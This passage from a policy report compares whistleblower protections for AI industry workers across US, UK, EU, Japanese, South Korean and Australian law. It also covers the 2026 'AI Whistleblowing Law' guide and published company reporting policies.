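In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, published *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators. It recommends protecting reports of danger to public safety, health or national security "independent of pathway", meaning that the law shouldn't specify how the harm would come about. SB 53 does specify this, so it might not cover someone who discovers a new kind of catastrophic risk. If a legislature wouldn't protect reports this broadly, Ganz and Koch would accept SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion as a minimum.

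The guide is written for the United States, but much of it addresses weaknesses in the five countries' laws. Its list of protected people includes outside testing firms and their staff, job applicants and board members, many of whom have little or no protection in the UK. It also calls for the agencies that receive reports about AI to have technical expertise, which the UK's current recipients mostly lack.

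Ganz and Koch also want the law to protect "duty speech", meaning concerns that people raise as part of their normal work. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a safety tester who reported a dangerous result was only doing their job and so was not protected. This rule alone would not have protected Ling Kong, the London bank auditor, because her employer objected to how she had criticised a colleague. Ganz and Koch's proposed burden of proof might have helped her more. Once a whistleblower had shown that the report contributed to the retaliation, the employer would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for independent, legitimate reasons. A court would still have to decide whether the bank's objection was independent of Kong's report.

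South Korea and Japan already go further than the guide on some points. The guide proposes presuming retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. The period is one year in Japan, for dismissal or discipline, and two years in South Korea. Ninety days is short because an AI company could wait until its next reorganisation to punish the worker.

Its proposals on money are more ambitious. Fines for retaliation would be a proportion of the company's revenue. A 1 per cent fine on a company with revenue of $5 billion would be $50 million, while Japan's maximum fine on a company for a retaliatory dismissal is roughly £150,000. The guide also recommends that legislators state that compensation covers lost shares, the part of a dismissed researcher's loss that UK law leaves most uncertain. It cites self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about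 $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity.

Many AI workers also depend on their employer for a visa, so a dismissal can force them to leave the country before their case is heard. Ganz and Koch propose giving them temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported happened. This would help a worker who reported that tests were skipped and had logs to support the claim.

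The guide's PDF and web versions differ on protecting public disclosures, such as those to the press. The PDF doesn't recommend it, on the grounds that it would be unprecedented in the US. The web version also calls it unprecedented, but says an excellent bill would include it, at least for imminent and material dangers to public health and safety. The UK, Australia and Japan already protect some disclosures to journalists.

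To show that whistleblower protections work, Ganz and Koch cite a figure that the protections surface 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. This is reasonable evidence that insiders notice things auditors miss, but it doesn't show how many of them spoke up because of a law. Fraud is also a crime with identifiable losses, unlike many of the dangers AI researchers worry about.

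### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code gives seven examples of signs of such a culture, including telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad evaluations.

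This covers variant C better than most national laws, because the information has to be about a risk, not a breach. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or safety, so the harm need not be likely. But because non-retaliation is only an example of a healthy culture, a company that dismissed one whistleblower could argue it still met the commitment in other ways. The researcher could report the dismissal to the EU's AI Office, but the code gives them no claim for compensation.

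The code's other commitments could help a researcher show that something had gone wrong. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers are supposed to go ahead with a release only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels. A company that skipped its biological weapons tests would struggle to explain how it knew those risks were acceptable.

A worker in London who reports a concern to the EU AI Office is normally making a wider disclosure, unless the developer's whistleblowing procedure for British staff names the Office.

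### What companies promise

A published policy at least saves staff from having to ask a manager how to raise a concern. Transformer criticised OpenAI's policy for containing little about specific protections and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company if the whistleblower sued. The July 2026 guide recommends that the board oversee the reporting channel instead, independently of executives and lawyers, and that whistleblowers get monthly updates on the investigation.

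Anthropic was about to publish its own policy when Transformer's article appeared in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and that nobody had publicly reported a whistleblowing or retaliation incident there since the summer. That is mildly encouraging, though there would also be no public incidents if staff felt unable to speak. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said another AI company had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

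A policy may also have legal effects the company did not intend. In Australia, a company that ignored its own whistleblowing policy might create an "improper state of affairs" that other staff could report, even if the company never meant the policy to be binding.

Koch also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. South Korea's Commission rarely grants protection, which is clear from its published figures but not from the text of the country's whistleblower Act. When Transformer's article appeared, OpenAI had not committed to releasing such figures, and it was unclear whether Anthropic would.
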